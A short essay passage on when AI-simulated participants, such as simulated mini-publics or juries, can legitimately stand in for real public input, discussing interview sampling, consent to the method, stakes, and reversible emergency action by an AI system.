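An official who can interview only a few people should start with those who have the most to lose. The official should then interview people the simulation is likely to represent badly, such as members of small groups and those whose views don't fit their party or religion. Interviews with typical supporters are less urgent, because models predict their answers best. The official still needs a random sample to correct the overall percentage, since people chosen for these reasons would distort it.

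Accuracy alone does not give a simulation the authority to replace a decision, but real consent to the method could supply some of that authority. Dworkin says that if a group has agreed in advance on how to settle its disputes, the agreement is a powerful argument for settling them that way. If the members of a housing cooperative vote to let a simulation choose the colour of the stairwell, they have consented to the method, though not to any particular colour. Those who voted against the method can campaign to end it, like any other outvoted minority.

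The case for replacing people with simulated participants is strongest where the stakes are low and nobody would have consulted the public anyway. Lazar and Manuali accept that equality and authorization matter much less for a chatbot's conversational manners than for the state's coercive power. A developer could let simulated mini-publics settle small questions of tone if users can appeal to human reviewers and a real mini-public writes the general rules. At the other extreme, a defendant convicted by a simulated jury would have a fair complaint even if a real jury would have reached the same verdict.

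In an emergency, an AI system may have no time to ask anyone. It could then act on its best estimate of what the people affected want, like the doctor with the unconscious patient. It should prefer actions they can undo, and let them decide what happens next as soon as it can reach them.
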